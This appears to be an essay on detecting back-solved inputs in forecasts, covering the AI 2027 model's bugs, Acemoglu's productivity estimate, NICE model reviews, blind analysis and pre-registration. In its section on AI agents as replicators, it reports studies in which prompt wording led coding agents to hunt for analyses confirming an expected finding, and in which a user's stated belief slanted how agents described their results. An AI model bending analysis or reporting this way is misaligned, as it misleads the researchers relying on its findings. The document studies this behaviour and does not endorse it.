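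A single bug accounts for nine of the 27 months. In the model, AI speeds up research by a factor that starts at about 1.1 and, with Lifland's median, reaches 8.5 when SC arrives. The code filled in the values between by multiplying by the same amount at each step, so the factor was √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06, at the midpoint. Lifland had meant to apply this rule only to the part of the factor above 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5. That part is √(0.1 × 7.5), or 0.87, at the midpoint, which makes the factor 1.87. Research in the published model therefore ran about 64% faster at the midpoint than Lifland intended.

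Someone rebuilding the model would have had to choose between these two formulas. If she chose the one Lifland intended, her date would have been nine months later than the published one, and she would have looked for the reason. titotal found the problem through the backcast instead.

According to a reply under *Comments on AI 2027*, the forecasters' median dates for SC were 2028, 2030 and 2033. The 2033 estimate came from forecasters at FutureSearch, who had not written the scenario but had worked on the same timelines forecast, so it isn't fully independent. Also according to the reply, 2027 was roughly the most likely single year for all the timeline forecasters, even though their medians were later.

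### Steering or ordinary error

The scenario's title includes the year 2027, and the corrections moved the forecast more than two years past that. A reader could reasonably wonder whether the forecasters had steered the model towards 2027.

The project hadn't run a backcast before publication, which explains how the bug survived. That doesn't rule out steering, because the forecasters had certainly seen the model's dates. The bug's effect on the two growth curves is better evidence against it. The bug made the superexponential curve, which the project defends, fit METR's past measurements badly, and made the exponential curve fit the earliest ones better than it should have. Anyone tuning the model to persuade readers would have wanted the opposite. Large errors can also make a forecast too late, as in Tom Davidson's takeoff model, where the project says that fixing a few inputs moved the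 median from about 2040 to about 2030.

Ordinary error seems the more likely explanation, but selective checking can bias which errors remain. Suppose a model starts with ten bugs, five that make the date too early and five that make it too late. Its authors expect an early date, so they look harder for mistakes when the result is late, and they catch four of the bugs that cause delay and only one of the others. Four of the five remaining bugs now make the date too early, even though the authors corrected every bug they found. A median of August 2027 wouldn't have seemed wrong to people writing a story set in 2027. If the bug had pushed the median to 2040, somebody would probably have found it before publication.

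The corrected date needs the same scrutiny. November 2029 is close to 2030, which Lifland had already given as his personal median, so the forecasters had little reason to keep looking for errors after they reached it. Outsiders chose most of the faults to be fixed, which reduces this concern.

The project did solve backwards in one place. It says it set the curve in *AI 2027*'s graph of time horizons "to roughly get superhuman coder (SC) at the right time". That method is fine for illustrating a story in which SC arrives in March 2027, which was the graph's purpose. But Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander then cited new measurements near the curve as support for the forecast. The project replies that the measurements would have looked even more favourable next to the central path of its actual model, which ran below the plotted curve in 2025. This reply is somewhat convincing, since the model's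 code was public before the new measurements came out. However, a bug in the plotting code had made the curve rise faster in 2025 than the project intended, so the graph was a poor test of the forecast.

### Acemoglu's 0.7% and the same formula with other inputs

For a published model that works like the toy forecast, with a few numbers multiplied together, a reviewer can replace one input at a time. The MIT economist Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated how much AI will raise total factor productivity over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. His formula is a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting:

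productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* describes where the inputs came from. A 2023 study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania found that AI could affect about 20% of US job tasks. Another study found that companies could profitably automate about 23% of suitable computer-vision tasks within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of tasks. Other research put the average saving in labour costs at about 27%. Labour is a little over half the cost of the work, so the saving on total cost is about 14.4%.

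4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%, or about 0.7% over ten years

The 23% is the weakest part of the derivation because it describes computer vision, while much of the work in the 20% is reading and writing.

In 2024 the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into the same formula. They got gains of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. Over ten years, that is roughly 0.7% to 12%, with a median near 7%. Acemoglu's answer is at the bottom of their range, and the top is about 18 times higher.

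Reaching the median doesn't take extreme inputs. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI will affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies. If AI also affects 60% of tasks, and cheaper computing makes 80% of those worth automating, then 48% of all tasks are worth automating. Multiplying that by Acemoglu's 14.4% saving gives a gain of 6.9%.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gets a still higher estimate. It keeps the 20% figure from the same 2023 study, but replaces the 27% saving with a productivity boost of 175.1%, extrapolated over ten years from experiments with successive AI models. It multiplies 19.9% by 175.1% and by a labour share of 57%, and gets about 20%, nearly 30 times Acemoglu's result. The larger boost accounts for a factor of about 6.5. Most of the rest comes from dropping the 23%, which amounts to assuming that every task AI can affect will be worth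 automating.

A reviewer who redoes this multiplication will find that 175.1% × 57% is 99.8%, so the formula treats the affected tasks as though AI had made them almost free. But a worker who becomes 175% more productive still needs about 36% of the time she needed before, a saving of 64%. Using 64% in place of 175.1% lowers the result from 20% to about 7%. For small changes, a productivity boost and a cost saving are nearly equal, which is probably why substituting one for the other looks harmless.

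| Inputs | Tasks affected | Total cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| 60% exposed, 80% of those worth automating | 48% | 14.4% | 6.9% |
| *Scaling Laws*, as published | 19.9% | 99.8% | 20% |
| *Scaling Laws*, with a 64% labour saving | 19.9% | 36% | 7% |

The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also kept Acemoglu's framework and re-estimated both factors from newer studies. It projects a gain of about 1.5% by 2035, roughly double his.

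None of this shows that Acemoglu picked his inputs to get a small number. He took each one from a published study, which he named. But the published studies allow anything from under 1% to about 12%, so an economist could reach a small or a large figure using respectable sources. The single figure of 0.7% therefore deserves much less weight than it would if other estimates of the same inputs had produced similar results.

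Re-estimating the inputs also doesn't test the formula itself. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the largest channels, such as faster research. The post argues that productivity growth could double if AI made research depend more on computing power. Acemoglu did mention scientific breakthroughs, but left them out because he thought large effects were unlikely within ten years. New estimates of the formula's two factors would still leave out this channel.

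Comparing AI with earlier technologies is another way to derive the value. Aghion and Bunel did this with electricity and computers, and estimated a gain of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year from the productivity booms that followed those technologies. This method needs no figures for tasks or savings, and its result is more than ten times Acemoglu's. But it assumes that AI belongs in the same class as electricity, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

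### Paying someone to take the model apart

England has made re-derivation routine for new medicines. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth their price, and generally accepts those that cost up to £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. The company that sells a medicine builds the model of its cost-effectiveness, and NICE pays an independent academic team to examine it. NICE's *Developing the guidance* sets out the steps:

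1. The company usually has 56 days to submit its evidence and a working model, in Excel, R or similar software, with full access to the code. The model has to match the written submission, and the company can't black out assumptions that have no data behind them.
2. NICE and the external group can ask for explanations and extra analyses within 21 days. The company has 14 days to answer.
3. The external group writes a critical report. It often changes the company's model and reruns it.
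4. The company checks the report for factual errors.
5. A committee decides which assumptions it believes, and NICE publishes the papers.

NICE (2024) advertised contracts for these groups worth up to £3 million over 21 months, which is very little compared with what the health service spends on medicines.

*The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses* (Carroll, Kaltenthaler, Hill-McManus and colleagues, 2017) covers 100 appraisals completed between 2009 and 2014. In 93 of them the external review group produced at least one new cost-effectiveness ratio, and the average was between eight and nine. About a third of the group's reports corrected outright errors, and 89% tested matters of judgement, where the company's assumption was not exactly wrong but others were reasonable. Nearly half offered a complete alternative to the company's main result.

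Differences in judgement often changed the results far more than errors did. In an appraisal of the cancer drug pemetrexed, the company's cost-effectiveness ratio was £33,732 per QALY. Correcting an arithmetic mistake raised it by £85, while changing everything the external group disagreed with raised it to £47,239.

In 81 of the appraisals, the committee published a first decision for consultation before its final one. The company had claimed a ratio below £20,000 in 33 of these, but only nine still had one in the first decision. In 20 of the other 24, the committee found no ratio it could accept. The next table shows whose figures committees preferred.

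| Preferred ratio | First decision (81 appraisals) | Final decision (100 appraisals) |
|---|---|---|
| External group's | 36% | 27% |
| Company's | 11% | 23% |
| Both | 9% | 17% |
| None, or unclear | 44% | 33% |

Committees rejected most medicines at first but eventually recommended 72 of the 100, some of them for fewer patients. Companies did better in the final decisions because they submitted new analyses and, in 23 cases, offered a price cut or similar deal. The external group's original analyses clearly influenced 47% of the final recommendations, but committees didn't always adopt its figures. For rivaroxaban, which prevents strokes, the company claimed £18,883 per QALY, the external group's analyses went as high as £62,568, and the committee settled on a range from £2,870 to £29,500.

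Even the most favourable submissions needed checking. Carroll, Houten and colleagues (2017), in *What is the evidence from past National Institute of Health and Care Excellence…*, found 26 submissions in which the company claimed less than £10,000 per QALY in every comparison. The committees initially turned back seven. They later recommended four of the seven in full, mostly at £10,000 to £30,000 per QALY, and restricted the other three to certain patients. One of the three was aripiprazole for teenagers with schizophrenia. The company had claimed £6,200 per QALY by comparing it with olanzapine, but the committee thought the right comparison was risperidone, which raised the figure above £30,000. Checking only the company's arithmetic would have missed this, because the difference came from the choice of comparison.

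Simple errors are common as well. *Assessment of technical errors and validation processes in economic models* (Radeva, Hopkin et al., 2020) examined all 41 company models that NICE appraised in 2017. Only two had no reported technical errors, and 20 had five or more, although every company had checked its model in some way beforehand. In eight appraisals an error was important enough to appear in the final document, and NICE still recommended all eight medicines. Compared with these models, the bugs in *AI 2027* look fairly ordinary.

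The companies see the process differently. *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025), from the British drug industry's trade body, the ABPI, relies on companies' own reports. In 46 of the 78 appraisals with a clear deciding ratio, that ratio was nearer to the external group's estimate than to the company's, and the share rose from 55% in 2023–24 to 70% in 2024–25. The ABPI argues that committees are growing more averse to risk, and doesn't read the result as a sign that its members' models are biased. It also argues that committees sometimes count uncertainty twice, by choosing cautious assumptions and then demanding a lower ratio.

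External groups are rewarded for finding optimism, so the direction of their corrections is weaker evidence than it seems. Canada has a similar system for cancer drugs, and *Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* covers 73 uses of them. The companies' estimates averaged $134,241 per QALY, while the reviewers' low and high estimates averaged $166,382 and $365,018. The company's figure was below the reviewers' low estimate in 52 cases and above it in 14. Reviewers' zeal could explain a high upper estimate, but it less easily explains why the companies' figures so often fell below the lower one.

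### AI agents as replicators

AI coding agents, which write and run programs by themselves, now make rerunning and rebuilding results much less work. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the data and code from published studies. Both agents reproduced a large share of the findings, Claude Code considerably more than Codex, and further tests suggested that memory of the published results wasn't the main reason. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) addresses the harder task of rebuilding results from the paper.

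The evidence is mixed on whether an agent will bend its analysis towards the answer its user wants, which matters to a reviewer who suspects back-solving. Alizadeh and colleagues found that subtle changes in a prompt's wording could push agents to try one statistical setup after another in search of one that confirmed the expected finding.

*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports a similar test on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question on which many human teams had reached conflicting answers from the same data. Claude Code and Codex each did the analysis 20 times. When the prompt included a researcher's prior belief, the agents chose different methods and described their results differently, but their average estimates and final verdicts did not shift. A reviewer who compared only the numbers would have missed the bias in the written account.

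These findings don't necessarily conflict, since a hint can change what an agent tries without changing the conclusion it draws from the data. That is less reassuring for AI timelines, where the data constrain the answer much less than a large international survey does. A reviewer can test for the hint's influence by running the same task twice, with one prompt mentioning a belief that the answer is 2028 and the other a belief that it is 2040. If the two forecasts differ, at least some of the difference came from the prompt.

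*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies in which agents carried out whole AI research projects. The agents began with marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results, although seven of the 11 people asked had expected the agent to cherry-pick or to p-hack, which means trying analyses until one looks statistically significant. Some collaborators argued that settling early on a negative result was also a shortcut. The agents' papers exceeded the conference's page limit, but the agents supplied a single script that reproduced every result.

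Running an agent many times adds little information if its errors are strongly correlated. For example, 20 runs whose errors correlate at 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent estimates, by the formula for dependent forecasts. An agent is also a poor choice for estimating inputs without seeing the originals. Any model trained on the public internet after April 2025 probably had *AI 2027* and several arguments about it in its training data, and a reviewer can't remove that influence.

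### How a second estimate loses its independence

Sometimes the second estimator copies the first one's sources. *Scaling Laws* and Acemoglu took the 20% from the same study, so their agreement isn't evidence that the figure is right. NICE has built some copying into its process. It used to have external groups develop their own analyses of several drugs at once. According to *Inside the ‘Black Box’ of Pharmaceuticalisation*, NICE introduced faster single-drug appraisals after complaints from companies and others, and this reduced the groups to reviewing the manufacturer's data. A group that edits the company's spreadsheet can change any number in it, but tends to keep its structure.

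That structure may itself be copied from an earlier model. *Economic Modeling Approaches in Recent NICE HTAs* reviewed guidance that NICE published between January and June 2026, and found that companies chose their type of model mostly because of precedent and the available data. Committees noted limitations or concerns in 64% of the appraisals. They overrode the structure in one case, and in two more they accepted the model only after it had been rebuilt.

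An estimator can also anchor on the original figure, starting from it and not adjusting far enough. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. A published estimate from a respected forecaster probably has a stronger effect than a meaningless number. Asking an expert whether 2 orders of magnitude a year is too high will tend to produce answers near 2. A reviewer with enough experts can measure the effect by showing the published value to only half of them. If that half gives a median of 1.6 and the other half gives 1, she should use the 1.

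Shared beliefs are harder to remove, because the estimators may never have read one another's work. The AI Futures Project mentions a forecast by Ted Sanders, a forecaster at OpenAI, whose median for the compute needed to run transformative AI was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's. Kokotajlo, who respects Sanders as a forecaster, thought this was far too high. A reviewer who asked five people who think like Kokotajlo would get five similar answers and might conclude that Sanders had chosen his number to make AI look distant. If she asked five people who think like Sanders, she might suspect Kokotajlo instead. She needs to ask people from both camps, and if their answers form two clusters, averaging them would produce a number that hardly anyone believes.

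## Fixing values before the result is known

Outside estimators tend to rely on a published number, so it is better for a forecaster to protect her inputs before she has a number to publish. Pre-registration means publishing inputs, methods or predictions, with a date, before anyone knows the result. Blinding means keeping the person who sets a value from seeing how it affects the result. Both stop a modeller from running the model, disliking the forecast date and going back to adjust the inputs. Pre-registration also leaves a dated document that a reviewer can compare with the final version. Blinding leaves less evidence, so the reviewer has to ask who held the hidden information and when they released it.

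### Blind analysis in physics

Physicists adopted blinding after some of them noticed that published results agreed too well. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* gives the example of a set of measurements comparing the lifetimes of two kinds of B meson, a short-lived particle. Given their stated uncertainties, the measurements agreed so closely that chance would produce such agreement only 1.5% of the time. Roodman draws no conclusion about any single measurement in the set.

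In October 2015 the Nobel-winning physicist Saul Perlmutter and the social psychologist Robert MacCoun published an essay in *Nature* urging biologists, psychologists and social scientists to adopt blind analysis. In this method, a computer or a colleague shifts the values by a hidden amount, and the researchers debug their work and make all their choices on the shifted values before they learn the real ones. According to Perlmutter, quoted in PsyPost's *‘Blind analysis’ could reduce bias in social science, biology research* (2015), people tend to look for errors "only when they get a surprising result", so their conclusions drift towards earlier ones. Researchers can still do more analysis after they see the real values, but MacCoun told Stanford News (2015) that they have to report it as "post-blind", meaning less credible.

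The hiding can be very simple. In the early 1930s Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, which in his apparatus was proportional to the angle between the electron source and the detector. He asked his machinist to pick an angle somewhere around 340 degrees and measured it accurately only when he was ready to publish. KTeV, a later experiment on particles called kaons, did the same thing in software. Its fitting program displayed

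shown value = (1 or −1) × true value + C

where the program chose both the sign and the constant C at random and kept them secret. Because of the random sign, the team couldn't even tell which way the true value moved when they changed something. They removed the blind one week before announcing the result.

A blind can hide a result and still show how much it changes when the analysis changes. *Measurement of Ω_m, Ω_Λ from a blind analysis of Type Ia supernovae* (Conley, Goldhaber and colleagues, 2006) estimated how much matter and dark energy the universe contains. The team added fixed secret offsets to both quantities, so that the main sample appeared to give about 1 for matter and 1.1 for dark energy. They chose these values to be far enough from earlier results that colleagues reviewing the work would remember the blind. If leaving out one supernova shifted the true answer by 0.1, the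 displayed answer also shifted by about 0.1, so the team could still find mistakes and measure how sensitive the result was. They also settled their error estimates before unblinding, so that they couldn't explain away a surprising answer by enlarging the errors.

Conley and colleagues published the real values, 1.26 and 2.20, although other evidence pointed to roughly 0.3 and 0.7. The uncertainties were large, and the result still fitted an accelerating universe, but a team that had seen those numbers early would have been strongly tempted to look for a bug.

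It also matters who keeps the secret value. *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025) describes how physicists at a Japanese accelerator added a secret offset to their microwave frequency and gave it, encrypted, to someone outside the collaboration. The people who wrote the blinding program and held the password weren't allowed to do the analysis. The team revealed the offset, −1,926 Hz, in May 2023. *AI 2027*'s forecasters have no similar arrangement.

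Physicists differ slightly on what to do after unblinding. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) says that the team must accept the result without changing any step, or the procedure isn't fully blind. Conley and colleagues would correct a mistake found after that, but publish the corrected and uncorrected results together. Their rule seems better for forecasting models, which often contain bugs.

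### Hiding a forecast's date

A timelines modeller could use the same method. Suppose a colleague edits the code to multiply every arrival time by 1.7 and keeps the factor secret. If the model's true output is 30 months, the modeller sees 51. If changing an input then cuts the 51 to 34, she learns that the change removes a third of the wait. That is enough to rank the inputs by their effect and to notice errors. She would also have to hide any chart that would reveal the true date.

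This blind would hide less from a forecaster than from a physicist. A physicist often can't tell which way a change of procedure will push the answer, but a forecaster knows without running the model that a faster growth rate brings the date closer. The secret factor would stop her from tuning the model to 2027, but she could still choose every input to favour an early date. To prevent that, other people would have to set the inputs, or she would have to answer questions whose effect on the date is hard to predict.

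### What registration did in economics

Economists began registering randomised trials in large numbers after the American Economic Association opened a registry in 2013. The registry requires only a basic description of each trial, but about half of researchers also attach a pre-analysis plan, which sets out the hypotheses they will test and how they will test them.

*Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) uses 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading journals. In 83 of the articles, the researchers had registered the trial before it ended, and 44 of those registrations included a pre-analysis plan. A result counts as significant at the 5% level when a statistic called z passes 1.96, so researchers who adjust an analysis until z passes 1.96 will produce too many results just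 above that threshold.

Among results close to 1.96, the share just above it was only 2 percentage points lower in registered trials than in unregistered ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among registered trials, the share was about 10 points lower in those with a plan than in those without one. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated how much more likely significant results were to be published than insignificant ones.

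| Trials | How many times likelier |
|---|---|
| Not registered | 1.67 |
| Registered | 1.65 |
| Registered without a plan | 2.09 |
| Registered with a plan | 1.38 |

These figures fit the idea that the detail in a plan constrains researchers, but they don't prove it, because researchers who write plans may be more careful anyway. When Brodeur and colleagues compared trials that had plans with unregistered trials, they found no clear difference near the 1.96 line, which they suggest could reflect who chooses to register. They found no difference at the looser 10% threshold either. They also warn that the benefit might disappear if journals made plans compulsory.

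Many registrations left researchers a lot of freedom in what to report. Some listed "health outcomes" rather than something specific, such as "incidence of cardiac arrest". About a third of the estimates in registered articles concerned outcomes missing from the registration, and eight articles reported none of their registered outcomes. Only 29 of the 83 registrations were made before the trial began.

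Brodeur and colleagues say they wrote their own plan after collecting the statistics but before recording which trials had registered, and that they can't prove they posted it before doing any analysis. Their plan didn't include the comparison of trials with and without plans, so they call that comparison exploratory.

### Whether modellers should register at all

Randomised trials suit registration because the researcher has a hypothesis and one main comparison to make. Building a model is messier. Lee et al. (2019) proposed that cognitive scientists, who build mathematical models of memory and decision-making, should register how they will develop, fit and evaluate those models. MacEachern and Van Zandt (2019) objected in *Preregistration of Modeling Exercises May Not Be Useful* that model development is subjective and exploratory. They worry that modellers who must commit early will apply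 a standard method without looking closely at their data, which they consider as bad as fitting noise. They also worry that this habit would harm future generations of cognitive scientists.

A computational modeller writing in the Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency* has similar reservations. The modeller's work is mostly exploratory and includes p-values mostly because reviewers ask for them. The post gives another purpose for registration: letting other people work out what the researcher did and knew at each stage. A reviewer looking for back-solved assumptions needs this information, though the modeller says providing it causes the most headaches of all.

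*Don't Interfere with my Art*, a reply on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, agrees that registration may be less useful while researchers are still guessing, but warns that readers could take the guesses as strong evidence. AI forecasts carry the same risk. Few people would object to a forecaster trying ten growth curves, but they would object to publishing the tenth as if it were the only one tried.

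Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* proposes blinding as a solution. A data manager scrambles the data, and the analyst can change the analysis as often as she likes before settling on a final version, without seeing how her changes affect the real result. This requires at least two people, and many forecasts are made by one person.

*Why I like preregistration* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, favors plans because readers can see where the final paper departs from them. It adds that a departure is "not a moral failure", since people can learn from data. It also recommends simulating data before collecting any and checking that the planned analysis recovers the values the researcher put in. A forecaster who tests her code on invented inputs can likewise fix most of the bugs before she sees a date she might like or dislike.

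*Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* describes a small trial, with people who build predictive models, that shows what a plan would have to prevent. The organisers asked six participants what else they might have tried if their model had scored worse than expected on the test data. Three described steps, such as retuning the model and testing it again, that would have compromised the score unless they reported them in full. The sample is tiny, but none of the steps sounds unusual.

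### Lifland's blinded estimate

Lifland estimated one of his inputs indirectly, which made it hard to steer. The input was the rate at which doublings of the time horizon get easier, written as a factor d. The 10% in the *AI 2027* model is a d of 0.9. In the AI Futures Project's reply to titotal, Lifland says he estimated the relative difficulty of doublings at several task lengths without knowing what his answers implied for d. Comparing the step from 1 to 4 hours with the step from 1 to 4 weeks gave about 0.93, and comparing 1 to 4 weeks with 1 to 4 years gave about 0.7.

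The blinding is believable because the conversion is awkward. With a 40-hour week, a 1-week task is 5.3 doublings longer than a 1-hour task, so going from 1 to 4 weeks takes d^5.3 times as much progress as going from 1 to 4 hours. If d is 0.93, that is about two thirds as much. With a 2,000-hour year, a d of 0.7 means that going from 1 to 4 years takes only 13% as much progress as going from 1 to 4 weeks. Few people could tell from "two thirds" or "13%" what date the model would produce.

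The date depends heavily on d, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. If the present doubling takes 5.5 months, as the project estimated at the time, and AI gives no extra help with research, the horizon becomes infinite after 5.5 ÷ (1 − d) months.

| d | Months until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|
| 0.93 | 79 |
| 0.92 | 69 |
| 0.7 | 18 |

Lifland used a median of 0.92. Someone trying to reach an early date would have used the blinded 0.7, or at least a value between the two. But 0.92 is almost the same as the old 0.9, so the exercise hardly changed the input.

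He gave two reasons for not going lower. The first was that 0.7 fits METR's past measurements badly. Checking a value against past data is ordinary calibration, but his 0.7 described the step from weeks to years, which the past data didn't cover. The poor fit is therefore evidence against using 0.7 for the whole curve, but only weak evidence about long tasks. The second reason was that 0.7 seemed too aggressive compared with extrapolations of other trends. That amounts to judging the input by its forecast, which the blind was supposed to prevent.

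Lifland published the blinded values and his reasons for departing from them, so a reader who rejects the second reason can recalculate the result with a lower d. He calls the estimates weak evidence that still matters because there is so little other evidence.

### Three methods and one forecaster

By August 2026 the forecasters were trying to choose all their inputs before seeing the results. Lifland and colleagues disclosed the one exception, which was that Lifland had looked early at the simple uplift model's output. The disclosure is useful, but a forecaster could work out that model's result mentally without running it, since Kokotajlo's medians require only a little over four doublings of 5 months each.

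Kokotajlo writes that he "didn't do the math in my head" and only guessed the inputs before the team calculated the dates. There is no reason to doubt him, but a reviewer can't check this. He also must have known the forecast he had published in April, which put the Automated Coder (AC) in mid-2028. The simple uplift formula then gave May 2028.

He was struck that three methods, which extrapolate time horizons, coding uplift and the revenue of AI companies, gave "basically the same answer, independently", and he made his forecast slightly more confident as a result. The data do come from different sources, since METR times people on tasks, Anthropic surveys its staff, and revenue comes from customers. If one of these trends had pointed to 2040, he would have had to explain the difference.

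The methods have much else in common, including the person who set their inputs. Each also needs a guess at the level that corresponds to AC, and that guess can be adjusted. For example, if AC will arrive when the leading company earns 30 times what it earns now, that takes 18 months if revenue grows tenfold a year and 25 months if it grows fivefold. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and used median growth rates of fivefold to sevenfold a year.

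All three methods also feed into the same AI Futures Model. Each mainly helps set how much effective compute AC requires, and the model then converts that into a date using the same assumptions about growth in computing power and AI's help with research. An error in those assumptions would move all three dates together. Three methods whose errors correlate at 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, by the formula for dependent estimates.

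The three forecasters' overall medians give another way to test this. Kokotajlo's was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030, a spread of 26 months even though all three had the same methods and data. Some of the spread comes from adjustments outside the model, because Lifland and Halstead both moved their dates later to allow for things it might have missed. The rest suggests that the methods agreed for Kokotajlo partly because he has consistent views about AI. A stronger test would have a different person apply each method, without consulting each other.

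In November, the 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic was far outside what the model had led the forecasters to expect, and Lifland and colleagues began listing hypotheses for why the model had been wrong. All three methods relied on that model, so their agreement couldn't have revealed the error.

### Predictions that reality can score

A forecaster can't adjust an outcome that hasn't happened yet, so dated predictions avoid many of these problems. *AI 2027* made many such predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares them with what happened and expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

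| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| When a leading company would be worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The SWE-bench score had been 72% at the start, so the actual gain was about a fifth of the predicted one. Respondents to a 2025 forecasting survey, who had nothing to do with the scenario, also guessed too high. They expected a score of 88% by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. The survey makes a shared misjudgement more likely than a figure inflated to suit the scenario's story, which a reviewer might suspect after seeing only the scenario's figure. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

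The grading also shows why it matters to fix the scoring rule in advance. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures and explained why. Time horizons got two grades. They were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published graph, which contained an error. Either could be called *AI 2027*'s prediction, and a reader who remembered only the graph would have marked it wrong.

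Some predictions were about things that nobody measures well. In February, the forecasters found AI's speed-up of software research behind the scenario's pace, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of what it was in early 2025. In November, the METR estimate put the closely related speed-up of overall progress five months ahead of the scenario. The forecasters treated this as a recent acceleration, and in one of their November calculations they assumed a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

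By August the forecasters estimated that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They had more data by then, but they had also dropped some old predictions, such as the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which included the SWE-bench miss. Dropping them is reasonable when the question is how fast things are moving now, but it may explain part of the rise. The worst miss in August was public awareness of AI, which had hardly changed according to a survey. In the comments, one of the forecasters passed on a suggestion that they should perhaps have left this category out because public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI improves, and noted that doing so would have shortened their timelines. The argument is good, but someone would have been much less likely to raise it if the prediction had come true.

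Kokotajlo used the grading as a further check on his dates. AC would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Unlike the three methods, this check uses a path he had published more than a year earlier and could no longer adjust. It still assumes that the scenario has the right shape and only its speed is wrong.

### A protocol for forecasters

A small team could follow these steps without much expense.

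1. Finish the code on invented inputs, including absurd ones, and fix the bugs.
2. Have someone other than the model's builder ask for each input separately, if possible from people who haven't seen any output. Where an input has an obvious effect on the date, ask about something from which it can be calculated, as Lifland did.
3. Write down each value with its range, its source or the reason for it, and the date.
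4. Lock the file by posting it publicly or giving it to someone outside the team. Add a few predictions that will come due within a year or two, with the rule for scoring them.
5. Run the model once on the locked inputs and publish that output, even if it looks silly.
6. Log every later change with the old value, the new value, the reason, and how far that change alone moved the date. If the change fixes a bug, keep both results.
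7. Publish any overall judgement that differs from the model as a separate number.

The AI Futures Project's April 2026 update nearly completes the sixth step. It lists the inputs that changed, with old and new values and a reason for each change, but not how far each change moved the forecast.

The fifth step is the hardest to follow because the first output is often implausible. If the locked inputs give 2190, even the forecaster won't believe the result. She can then change whatever she thinks is wrong, and the log will show that she changed it after seeing 2190. A reviewer may well agree with the change, but the new date isn't independent support for what the forecaster already believed.

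### Ways around a commitment

A timestamp proves that a value existed on a certain day, but the forecaster may already have run the model fifty times privately. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledged this gap in their own plan, and no registry can close it for a model that runs on a laptop. Someone could also lodge several sealed forecasts, with dates from 2027 to 2045, and later open only the one that did best. Registering every version publicly solves that second problem.

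A forecaster who commits to a number may already have privately checked what result it gives. Committing to a rule instead partly solves this problem. Suppose she writes in January that her doubling time will be whatever a least-squares fit gives for the models METR tests between January and June. She can't have tried that value privately, because the measurements don't exist yet. This works for inputs that somebody will soon measure, such as time horizons or revenue. It doesn't work for the uplift that corresponds to AC, because nobody can measure that before AC arrives. The best she can do for that input is to have other people estimate it.

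The rule also has to be specific. "We will update the growth rate in light of new evidence" allows any growth rate, just as "health outcomes" allowed economists to report nearly anything about health. In a useful rule, the forecaster specifies the data source, the cut-off date, the fitting method, and what they will do if METR changes its set of tasks halfway through, as it did in January 2026.

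## Deciding whether a value was back-solved: the dispute over Bio Anchors

Few forecasters lock their inputs in advance, so a reviewer often finishes an audit with a number that determines the result but has little evidence behind it and no record of how its author chose it. The reviewer must still work out why the author chose that number, and this is where auditors most easily go wrong.

The longest public argument about whether a value was back-solved concerns Bio Anchors, the 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), judges that date about twenty years too late and attributes most of the error to one input. One of his readers suspects that Cotra started with the date and chose inputs to produce it.

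### How the model gets to 2050

Cotra defines transformative AI as software that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), an interview, she describes this as an economy that doubles every two and a half years, compared with about 25 years today. Her model works like the toy forecast, but uses a wide range of values for the computation required. The chance that a developer can train such a system by a given year is the chance that it needs less computation than somebody can afford.

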